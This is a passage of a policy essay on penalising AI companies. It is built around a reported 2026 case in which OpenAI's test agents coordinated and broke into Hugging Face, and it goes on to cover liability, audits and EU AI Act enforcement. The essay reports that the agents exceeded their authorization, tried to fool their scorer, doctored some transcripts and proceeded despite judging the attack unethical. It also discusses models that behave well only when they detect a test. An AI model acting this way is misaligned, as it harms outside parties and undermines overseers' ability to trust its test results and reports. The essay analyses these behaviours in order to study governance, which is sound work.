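Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the attack to law enforcement and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model the agents ran on.

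According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its own role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

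Their report also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said the agents were trying to get the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI added in August that its scorer never made the check the agents were trying to beat, so the attack gained them nothing. The explanation of the motive changed within five weeks, but the basic facts of the intrusion did not, so a penalty based on the intrusion would not have needed revision.

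### Why the breach was easy to prove

Hugging Face had its own records, which matters because a developer's records may be unreliable. The agents tried to deceive the scorer by doctoring their transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An intruder with full control of a server may be able to alter the victim's logs too, but falsifying two companies' records consistently is harder than falsifying one company's.

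The intrusion was also easy to distinguish from lawful conduct. A developer may test a model's hacking ability, and a company may hire people to attack its own network. But Hugging Face knew it had not given these agents permission, and establishing that did not require judging OpenAI's safety methods.

Attribution was the weaker part. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, and the decisive evidence came from OpenAI's monitoring. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its role (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*). Investigators might have traced the agents without OpenAI's help, but it could have taken much longer, and a less forthcoming developer might have said nothing.

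The same agents also entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI disclosed these smaller intrusions on 28 July, after further reporting by Reuters. Journalism and OpenAI's own review revealed them, so a typical intrusion is probably less visible than the Hugging Face breach, which was large and hit a company that watched its network closely.

### The case for penalising only detectable, one-sided harm

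If a state penalised an AI company only when its systems detectably harmed outsiders, a careless test, a vague safety framework or an undeclared training run would bring no penalty as long as it hurt nobody.

Plaintiffs could prove most of these cases in court. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil expects harms from AI to be fairly concentrated and traceable, though not perfectly, to particular systems and the companies behind them. He favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He argues that courts would find this easier to apply than negligence because they wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

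Lawful research would also be better protected. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, wants regulation to target "demonstrable harms" while leaving room for innovation. He writes that conduct that is illegal for a human should remain illegal when an AI system carries it out, but that regulation should go no further. Stoica is a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded Databricks and other technology companies, so he may benefit from light rules. His point still holds for a developer who wants to run an unusual experiment, who could do so without asking a regulator as long as the danger stayed within its own systems.

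Strict liability would leave regulators with fewer disputes about safety methods to settle. Weil doubts that any set of rules could guarantee safety, short of a ban on models above some level of capability, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. An agency trying to prevent the Hugging Face breach by regulation would have had to decide how to isolate a hacking test, who should watch it and which safeguards OpenAI could switch off. Under strict liability, a court would only have to decide whether the agents caused the damage and how much it cost.

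These are good arguments for penalising harm, but neither writer wants to penalise harm alone. Stoica would keep pre-release testing as a baseline and add continuous independent assessment. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), Weil also supports penalties for companies that break reasonable safety rules, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, shares the distrust of a central regulator, but his proposal is even further from a harm-only policy. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a customer uses a phone to commit fraud.

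That protection would not extend to a case like the Hugging Face breach. More than a year before it, Ball imagined an OpenAI model escaping from a test and defrauding strangers on the internet, and wrote that few would dispute the company's liability. Harm from a company's own test is easier to attribute because no customer is involved. If a customer orders an agent to rob a bank, a court has to divide the blame between them and the company.

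Hugging Face also bore the harm without taking part in the test or having anything to gain from it. Weil (2024) observes in *The limits of liability* that most of the risk from AI falls on third parties "who have no choice in the matter". Flaws in Hugging Face's software did help the agents get in, and a court might consider that when setting compensation.

### Harm does not settle fault

OpenAI admits that its agents caused the damage, but this does not establish whether the company was at fault. How much fault matters depends on the legal standard.

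| Standard | What the accuser has to prove | Evidence in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company's system caused the harm | Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's admission |
| Negligence | The company also failed to take reasonable care | Missed warnings, mostly known from OpenAI's own account |
| Recklessness | Someone at the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead | Messages and decisions from May to July, if they show such knowledge |
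| Intent | Someone at the company wanted the break-in | Nothing in the published reports |

Strict liability and negligence also give companies different incentives. Suppose a hacking test has a 10% chance of causing a break-in that costs outsiders $50 million. A new monitor would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 4%, saving outsiders $3 million on average. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $5 million without the monitor and $4 million in total with it, so it buys the monitor. Under negligence, the company owes no damages if a court finds its precautions reasonable. If no other developer uses such a monitor, a court will probably not require one, and the company saves $2 million by not buying it.

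Weil makes this argument in general terms. He thinks only strict liability encourages developers to look for better practices, since the standard of reasonable care requires only established ones.

The drawback is that even the company with the monitor pays $2 million on average for the remaining risk. Weil replies that this should discourage only work whose risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidise research that benefits others. His reply is sound if courts measure damage accurately, but Ball reports that American courts have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and a company that can't predict the cost may cancel useful tests.

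Existing law may not impose strict liability for these break-ins. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Weil quotes a widely used legal summary, under which an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but stolen credentials and copied datasets are hard to classify as "physical harm", so the rule could fail to cover the cases that are easiest to prove.

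Some newer proposals have a similar gap. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues for strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach did not cause one, so the proposal would not cover it. A legislature that wanted to penalise ordinary intrusions would have to name them in the law.

### Was OpenAI negligent?

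In negligence cases, courts often treat a violation of a safety statute or a departure from industry standards as powerful evidence of fault, according to Lawfare. Warnings a company ignored can also matter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

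OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. The security team made some repairs, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI (2026) also concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

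OpenAI has a partial defence, because a test of a model's full hacking ability cannot use safeguards that make the model refuse to hack. An alarm triggered by any hacking would also have been useless. But a monitor could have alerted staff to attacks on outside systems without lowering the models' scores, so the test's purpose doesn't explain why nobody stopped the attack.

The public evidence makes negligence plausible but doesn't prove it. Hindsight bias is a risk here too. Intrusions by other developers' models suggest that OpenAI's precautions may not have been unusually poor, although a whole industry can be careless. The most useful missing evidence is who heard about the team's observation from May and what they decided to do.

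### Criminal law and a guilty mind

Serious crimes usually require a person who intended to do wrong or knowingly risked it. Prosecutors would have a promising case if the agents were human, because one agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is consistent with the other evidence, since an agent can knowingly enter a system without authorization and not intend to damage it.

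But an AI system is neither a legal person nor an employee. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit within their jobs and for its benefit. English law does so for crimes its senior managers commit. Both require a human with a guilty mind, so prosecutors would have to show what OpenAI's staff knew and could not use the agents' reasoning to convict the company.

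Slabe discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the firm that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe objects that courts would then decide guilt without considering the firm's precautions. Courts would still have to infer a state of mind, perhaps from a pattern of harmful conduct that is hard to prove.

His alternative is a new offence modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

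Requiring the company to prove it took care makes sense because the company has the evidence. It would also ease the catch-22 Kaplow describes over access to evidence. But it raises the risk of wrongly punishing a careful company, which might be unable to prove its care because it kept poor records. A criminal conviction for failing to prove care would be hard to justify, and a civil fine would do less damage if the court was wrong.

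The offence would also reopen the dispute about safety methods, because a court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable. A harm-only policy avoids that dispute only if it ignores fault. Proof of harm without fault is a good basis for compensation but a weak one for punishment. To punish OpenAI beyond making it pay for the damage, the state would still need evidence of fault from inside the company.

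### The inquiries into OpenAI

Several officials have asked for that evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management, chaired by Senator Josh Hawley, was investigating OpenAI's handling of the breach. In a letter, Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests and complained that it had "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that he asked 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October.

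In a separate letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate and reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. He set a deadline of 24 September. In the House, Casar called an earlier reply from OpenAI insufficient because the company had not released the logs he asked for.

These letters request evidence but do not establish a breach. A congressional committee cannot fine a company, but a state attorney general can sue for penalties. Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August under the state's consumer-protection laws, after the joint demand from 15 states.

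Wijk and colleagues view the redactions more favourably than Hawley does, writing that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cases they flag. But they looked mostly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. The independent evidence about the attack is therefore fairly strong, but most of what the public knows about OpenAI's fault comes from OpenAI itself.

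### Shavell's test of liability

Even when harm can be proved in court, the threat of paying for it may not make companies careful enough. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

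A little algebra shows how much the second and third points matter. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of a harm h by d. Society gains from the precaution if

c < d × h.

A company that worries only about liability will take the precaution if

c < d × s × min(h, w),

where s is the chance that it has to pay after causing harm and w is the most it can pay.

A precaution that lowers the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth up to $1 billion to society. A company that can pay at most $100 billion and has a 50% chance of escaping payment will spend no more than $50 million on it. The Hugging Face breach was far smaller than this catastrophe, so OpenAI's ability to pay was not the problem. For larger disasters, a policy that penalizes companies only for harm lets them ignore most of the expected damage when deciding what to spend on precautions.

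Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, which shows that a developer can escape a lawsuit even when the intrusion is well documented. Slabe thinks this was rational for a smaller company that depends on the wider AI industry. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the repairs, and OpenAI admitted it to a programme that gives defenders special access to its models. Hugging Face may also have recovered its losses privately. A harm-only policy should not depend on victims to enforce it, because a public authority with power to bring its own case could penalise an intrusion even if the victim does not sue.

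Developers know their models and tests far better than a regulator does, which is a reason to let them choose the precautions and make them pay for mistakes through liability. But OpenAI had the records of the attack for a week without realising what its agents were doing. A company can only act on a risk that the right people know about, which supports a duty to monitor tests, even if each company chooses how.

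An advantage of liability is that courts get involved only after harm occurs, while regulation costs every company money all the time. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulators have imperfect information and injurers may escape payment, so neither system alone reduces risk to the right level. For AI, liability could cover the many small intrusions that no regulator foresees, and basic safety duties could cover the few that could become disasters.

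### Irreversible harm

Some losses could not be undone even if the company had unlimited money. A court cannot bring back a patient who died during an attack on a hospital, or recall every copy of a dangerous model that an agent has released. Compensation may still help the survivors, and a penalty may make the next developer more careful.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July. If the agents had shut down hospital equipment instead, patients could have died a week before anyone knew which company to contact.

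The threat of a penalty can still prevent irreversible harm if it persuades companies to take precautions, but it works less well on dangers they fail to recognise. No published report suggests that anyone at OpenAI weighed the gain from attacking Hugging Face against a possible fine. OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the agents were doing. A general fear of liability might have led to better monitoring, but a rule requiring monitoring would have been more direct.

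| | Contained intrusion, as at Hugging Face | Intrusion with irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | The victim, if it watches its network, and the developer | Many people, once the damage occurs |
| Can they tell it from lawful conduct? | Yes, because the victim knows whom it allowed in | Yes, once they know that an intrusion caused the damage |
| What does hiding it cost? | Little for a small intrusion, more for one that leaves many traces | More, because a disaster draws investigators |
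| Does anyone find it before the damage? | Sometimes before it gets worse | Perhaps not, without live monitoring |
| Can investigators attribute it? | Usually, with the developer's records | Probably, if the records survive |
| What penalty does the evidence support? | Compensation, plus a fine if inside records show fault | The same, but no penalty repairs the loss |

### Insurance as a reply

To address these problems, Weil, a defender of liability, would require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to insure itself.

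Requiring insurance makes more money available for victims and gives a cautious outsider a say in the decision. Insurers would have to judge safety methods, as regulators do, but they would lose their own money if they judged badly. Weil concedes that the requirement is partly regulation, since it applies before any harm occurs. It would also have to cover internal tests, because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release.

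No policy could cover an unlimited loss, though, and insurers may avoid risks they cannot price. Ball describes a panic in the American insurance market by the 1980s, when uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns struggling to get insurance. Insurers know much less about frontier AI than they knew about day care, so a strict insurance requirement could at first effectively ban some models, whether or not they were dangerous.

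### Punitive damages for near misses

Because a catastrophe could cause more harm than any insurance would cover, Weil proposes charging companies for near misses, while they can still pay. If a system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages based on that larger risk.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected cost of that risk was

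0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Each victim would then receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

The Hugging Face breach is a natural candidate for punitive damages, since OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But the amount would depend almost entirely on the estimated risk of catastrophe. A 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would mean punitive damages of $2 billion, while a 0.001% chance would mean $10 million. No published evidence shows which estimate is closer to the true risk. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That is a fair reply to regulators who would set rules with no better numbers, but it doesn't make a $2 billion award more reliable.

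American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and are reluctant to make them a large multiple of the compensation. In the clinical-trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil wants courts or legislatures to allow punitive damages in negligence and strict liability cases too. Without that change, punishing OpenAI would again depend on what its staff knew.

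The proposal also depends on someone detecting near misses. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems produced a detectable near miss, the award would have to be $20 billion for companies to bear the full $2 billion risk on average. An award that large would face the same limits as large fines. If a dangerous system gave no warning before the catastrophe, there would be no near-miss case in which to award the damages. Weil accepts that liability works poorly when such warnings are unlikely.

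Companies might also learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the larger danger. A developer could stop its agents from entering other companies' servers while leaving them just as likely to deceive their testers. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the catastrophic risk, so that companies gain most from precautions that reduce both. Judging that link would be difficult and would bring contested safety science back into the courtroom.

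Near-miss damages could also make evidence scarcer. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. A $2 billion award, like any very large fine, would give a company a strong reason to withhold such material. A safe harbor could help, but the court would need a way to check that the company had handed over everything.

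## Weak safeguards inside a company and refusal of inspection

A developer that runs too few tests, or lets its own staff use a powerful model with little monitoring, may hurt nobody and leave no trace outside the company. An intrusion leaves a victim who has logs, and a secret training run needs chips and power. The careless private test from the opening section leaves neither kind of evidence, so it is the hardest breach to punish.

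### Why outsiders learn so little

Almost all the evidence is inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers, or evaluators they hire to test finished products, do most of the checking. But companies can start using a system internally long before the product is finished. The paper cites research suggesting that they may use their best systems internally for long periods to speed up their own work, including the development of the next system. Such a model may have wider permissions than any public product, and regulators may not know that it exists.

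Inspecting a company's records would not always settle whether its safeguards are adequate, because experts disagree about what counts as adequate. Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous behaviour in 30 trials and never sees it. At 95% confidence, that rules out only a rate above about 10%. With 300 trials and no occurrences, the limit falls to about 1%. Experts can accept these figures and still disagree about whether 1% is low enough, or whether the trials resembled real use.

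A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal to show how hard it is to verify even a much narrower technology. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. But an AI model might learn to behave well under test without anyone at the company wanting it to, so a misleading test result is weak evidence of fraud.

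This is already a practical problem. One leading model of 2026 reportedly reasoned about being tested about 29% of the time. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour, although it does not show that the model behaved better when it suspected a test. If a model always behaves well in the trials it recognises, only the other trials are informative. If it recognises 29% of 300 trials, 213 useful ones remain, and the upper limit on the rate of dangerous behaviour rises from about 1% to 1.4%. If it recognises 90%, only 30 remain, and the limit is back near 10%. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so nobody can be sure how many trials were useful.

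### The case for punishing these breaches anyway

States punish drunk drivers even when they get home safely, because punishing them only after a crash would be too late for the victim. The same reasoning applies to a developer that gives a poorly tested model access to its internal servers. If the model could steal its own weights or sabotage the next model's training, the first visible harm might also be irreversible, and a regulator that punished only actual harm could not act until then.

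Kierans and colleagues add that the danger can arise during development, before anyone has decided how to use the model. They compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the industry could pay. American law caps the liability of nuclear operators at the insurance available to them, but the cap does not limit how severe an accident can be. They conclude that the rules on responsibility must be in place once the risk is visible.

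The law can address the problem of hidden evidence by requiring companies to create better evidence. Suppose it had required the company with the careless test to write a test plan in advance, log each trial and record a digital fingerprint of the model tested. An auditor could then see the outdated version and the missing trials without relying on a witness. A missing log would be a separate breach that is easy to prove.

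Aviation works roughly this way. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires manufacturers to document their work and keep it traceable throughout the life of the software, so that authorities can audit it. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US Congress, would require AI developers to preserve forensic records, according to National Law Review.

Paperwork can be in order even when safeguards are weak, though. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. An AI developer could likewise keep perfect logs of tests it chose because its model would pass them. Brundage mentions that a developer could also show auditors a safer model than the one its staff use. Comparing the two models' fingerprints would expose the substitution, but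 only if the auditor could also inspect the servers running the internal model.

### Auditors and contested judgments

The opposing case starts from the disagreement among experts. If nobody knows which tests are adequate, an auditor who declares a company's tests inadequate is enforcing an opinion. A developer with an unusual but sound approach could be fined or lose a product launch because the auditor prefers the usual one. Other developers would then copy the auditor's favourite tests, even if better ones existed, and everyone's models might have the same undetected flaws.

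Governments may be badly placed to correct such mistakes. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. It also notes that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. Experts move to those companies too, and by the time the report appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. A regulator that excludes everyone with such ties may have few people left to appoint.

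This objection is strong against punishing a company whenever one auditor disagrees with its methods, but much weaker when every competent auditor would reject the work. Suppose an auditor rejects 80% of inadequate test programmes and 30% of adequate ones. If a single auditor decides, p − q is 0.5. If three auditors must agree, and their errors are independent, they reject 51% of the inadequate programmes and 2.7% of the adequate ones, so p − q is about 0.485. The fine needed to deter a breach worth $200 million rises only from $400 million to about $412 million, while the chance of punishing a compliant company falls by more than 90%.

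Three auditors trained from the same handbook would make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Still, a rule that allowed fines only for work no competent expert would defend could deter the worst cases without resolving the scientific disputes. It would not cover many tests that were merely poor. For those, an order to repeat the test is better than a fine, because a mistaken order takes some of the company's time and may still produce useful evidence.

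### Punishing refusal in place of the hidden breach

Many countries punish drivers who refuse a breath test about as severely as drivers who fail one. Otherwise drunk drivers would refuse. The police don't have to prove that the driver was drunk, only that they made a lawful request and the driver declined it. An AI regulator can punish refusal in the same way. It may never learn how carefully a company tested its model, but it knows whether the company answered a letter or let an inspector in.

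The fine for refusing has to be close to the fine for the breach. Let F be the fine for the hidden breach, R the fine for refusing, π the chance that inspectors find the breach once inside, and S the cost to the company of exposing its secrets. A company that has committed the breach lets the inspectors in if

πF + S < R.

Suppose F is $600 million and π is 0.6. The visit then costs a guilty company $360 million on average, plus S. If R is also $600 million, the company allows the inspection as long as exposing its secrets would cost less than $240 million. If R is $10 million, the company refuses, because paying the fine costs less than letting inspectors look for the breach.

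Leaving false alarms aside, a compliant company lets inspectors in if S, its loss from exposing secrets, is less than R, the penalty for refusing. A heavy fine for refusal therefore also falls on innocent companies whose secrets are so valuable that S exceeds R. The regulator can avoid much of that harm by reducing S, for example by inspecting at the company's offices and copying as little as possible.

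Punishing refusal does not help if the company appears to cooperate but lies. It might answer every question on time and leave out the one experiment that went wrong. The regulator then has to prove that the answer was incomplete, which again requires evidence from inside the company. But a lie can be easier to prove than careless testing, because one email or one employee may contradict it, and nobody has to decide what good testing looks like.

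### How the AI Act connects requests, tests and fines

The EU's AI Act already makes refusing inspection punishable. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, in three connected steps.

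Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can begin by demanding the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information.

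If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to request access through an API (a way for outside software to use the model) or other means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, without first showing that the answers were insufficient.

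The penalties are in the European Commission's *Article 101* text. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules;
- fails to comply with an information request, or answers it falsely or incompletely;
- ignores a measure that the Commission has requested, such as one to reduce a risk;
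- fails to give access for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is the same for all four, so a company can't lower it by refusing access. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. In the earlier example, skipping a safeguard gained such a company about $7.7 million. A $600 million fine would deter that even if violators were only 1.3 percentage points more likely to be punished than compliant companies. The actual fine would probably be lower, since it has to be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

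The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for these powers. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can request every level of access that the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights and the servers that run it. It can also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' work. A developer that can't see the tests can't train a model to pass them, which reduces one cause of misleading results. The model might still recognise that it is being tested, even if the test is unfamiliar.

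The regulation also gives companies some protection against a mistaken fine. A provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and it can then see the documents they mention. In urgent cases the Commission may act on a "prima facie" finding (one based on initial evidence) before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market. This lower standard makes sense for a temporary measure, for the same reasons that apply to a precautionary pause.

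### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and it first used them later that month to request information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* calls the requests the EU's first step to enforce the Act against these developers. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

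Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For general-purpose models, silence appears to be punishable whatever the title, because under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information, though no public case has tested this yet. For certain other AI systems, according to Mondaq, a provider may ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine if it answers and misleads the office.

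On 1 September the Commission confirmed the requests and said they can precede a formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Ten days later its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, so that it depends less on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

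The companies answered the Commission's first requests, but it wanted more information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic new questions on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Both companies had filed incident reports, but she said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An incomplete answer may therefore show poor monitoring rather than concealment, but poor monitoring may itself be a breach, and Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent.

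In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The same sources said the earlier questions came in October. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Those proceedings would test how far the Act applies inside a company. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during that research. If that argument fails, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months with little risk of enforcement under the Act. A recall would not help, because the model would not be on the market.

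The planned cases also began with visible intrusions. So far, the Commission has not publicly shown that it can find weak safeguards at a company whose agents have not attacked anyone. Mätzler describes two tools the AI Office has launched, one for whistleblowers and one for complaints. These may give it leads to investigate.

### When a refusal suggests guilt

A regulator can fine a company for refusing a lawful request without deciding why it refused. But the regulator is justified in treating the refusal as evidence of a hidden breach only if guilty companies refuse much more often than innocent ones.

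Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has weak safeguards. It asks to read one set of test logs at the company's offices. If 60% of guilty companies would refuse and only 5% of innocent ones would, Bayes' rule puts the chance of guilt after a refusal at

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%.

Now suppose the regulator asks for a full copy of the weights on a government server. A thief who stole that copy would have the whole model, so many careful companies would object. If 80% of guilty companies and 60% of innocent ones refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only from 20% to 25%. It is very weak evidence of guilt, much as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was weaker evidence of banned weapons than American officials believed.

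These refusal rates are invented. A regulator should be more suspicious if the company gave the same access to a customer or a friendly evaluator, turned down an offer to let a neutral expert look on the regulator's behalf, or cooperated until the regulator asked about one particular week. A company seems more likely to be protecting its technology if it explains which secret is at risk and proposes another way to answer the question.

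Brundage suggests using neutral auditors to separate the two motives, since an auditor can confirm that a claim is true without passing on all the evidence behind it. He also notes that a legal duty to share information removes one honest reason for refusing, because a company no longer gives its rivals an advantage by disclosing alone.

The EU's rules similarly make secrecy a weaker excuse. Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets, so the company must hand over the document, and the rules then limit who else may see it. The Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claim for each document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does neither, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. Outside experts must keep what they see secret, and the Commission checks whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous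 12 months.

Companies still have legitimate fears about giving evaluators employee-level access with logging switched off. They can't easily check what an evaluator copied, and the access gives a thief one more way in. If a company refuses this access but offers a supervised session on its own machines, the regulator has little reason to presume guilt, and it should accept the session if that would answer its question.

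| | Weak testing or safeguards inside a company | Refusal of a lawful inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | Staff, and outside evaluators if they have access | The authority that asked |
| Can they tell it from lawful conduct? | Only in extreme cases | Yes, if the request and deadline were clear |
| What does hiding it cost? | Very little, unless the law requires detailed records | A company can't hide a refusal, but it can send a misleading answer instead |
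| Does anyone find it before the damage? | Rarely | Yes, if the authority asks early enough |
| Can investigators attribute it? | Yes, once they have the records | Yes |
| What penalty does the evidence support? | An order to repeat the work, or a fine if no competent expert would defend it | A fine for the refusal, and closer inspection |

### Who pays the auditor, and what follows

Requests and inspections depend on the regulator knowing whom to ask. Routine audits check every covered company, including those that have attracted no suspicion. Several American arrangements now include some form of routine audit, but they differ in who controls the auditor.

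| Arrangement | Who pays | What the auditor can see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | Presumably the Commission, which appoints the experts | Up to everything an employee can see | A hearing, then possibly a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Enough to judge compliance with the developer's own framework | The full report goes to the state, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |
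| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Presumably the developer that hires a verifier | Depends on the terms of the verification | No general bar on developing or releasing the model |
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluator decide | Whatever the company agrees to show | Publicity, if the evaluator may publish |

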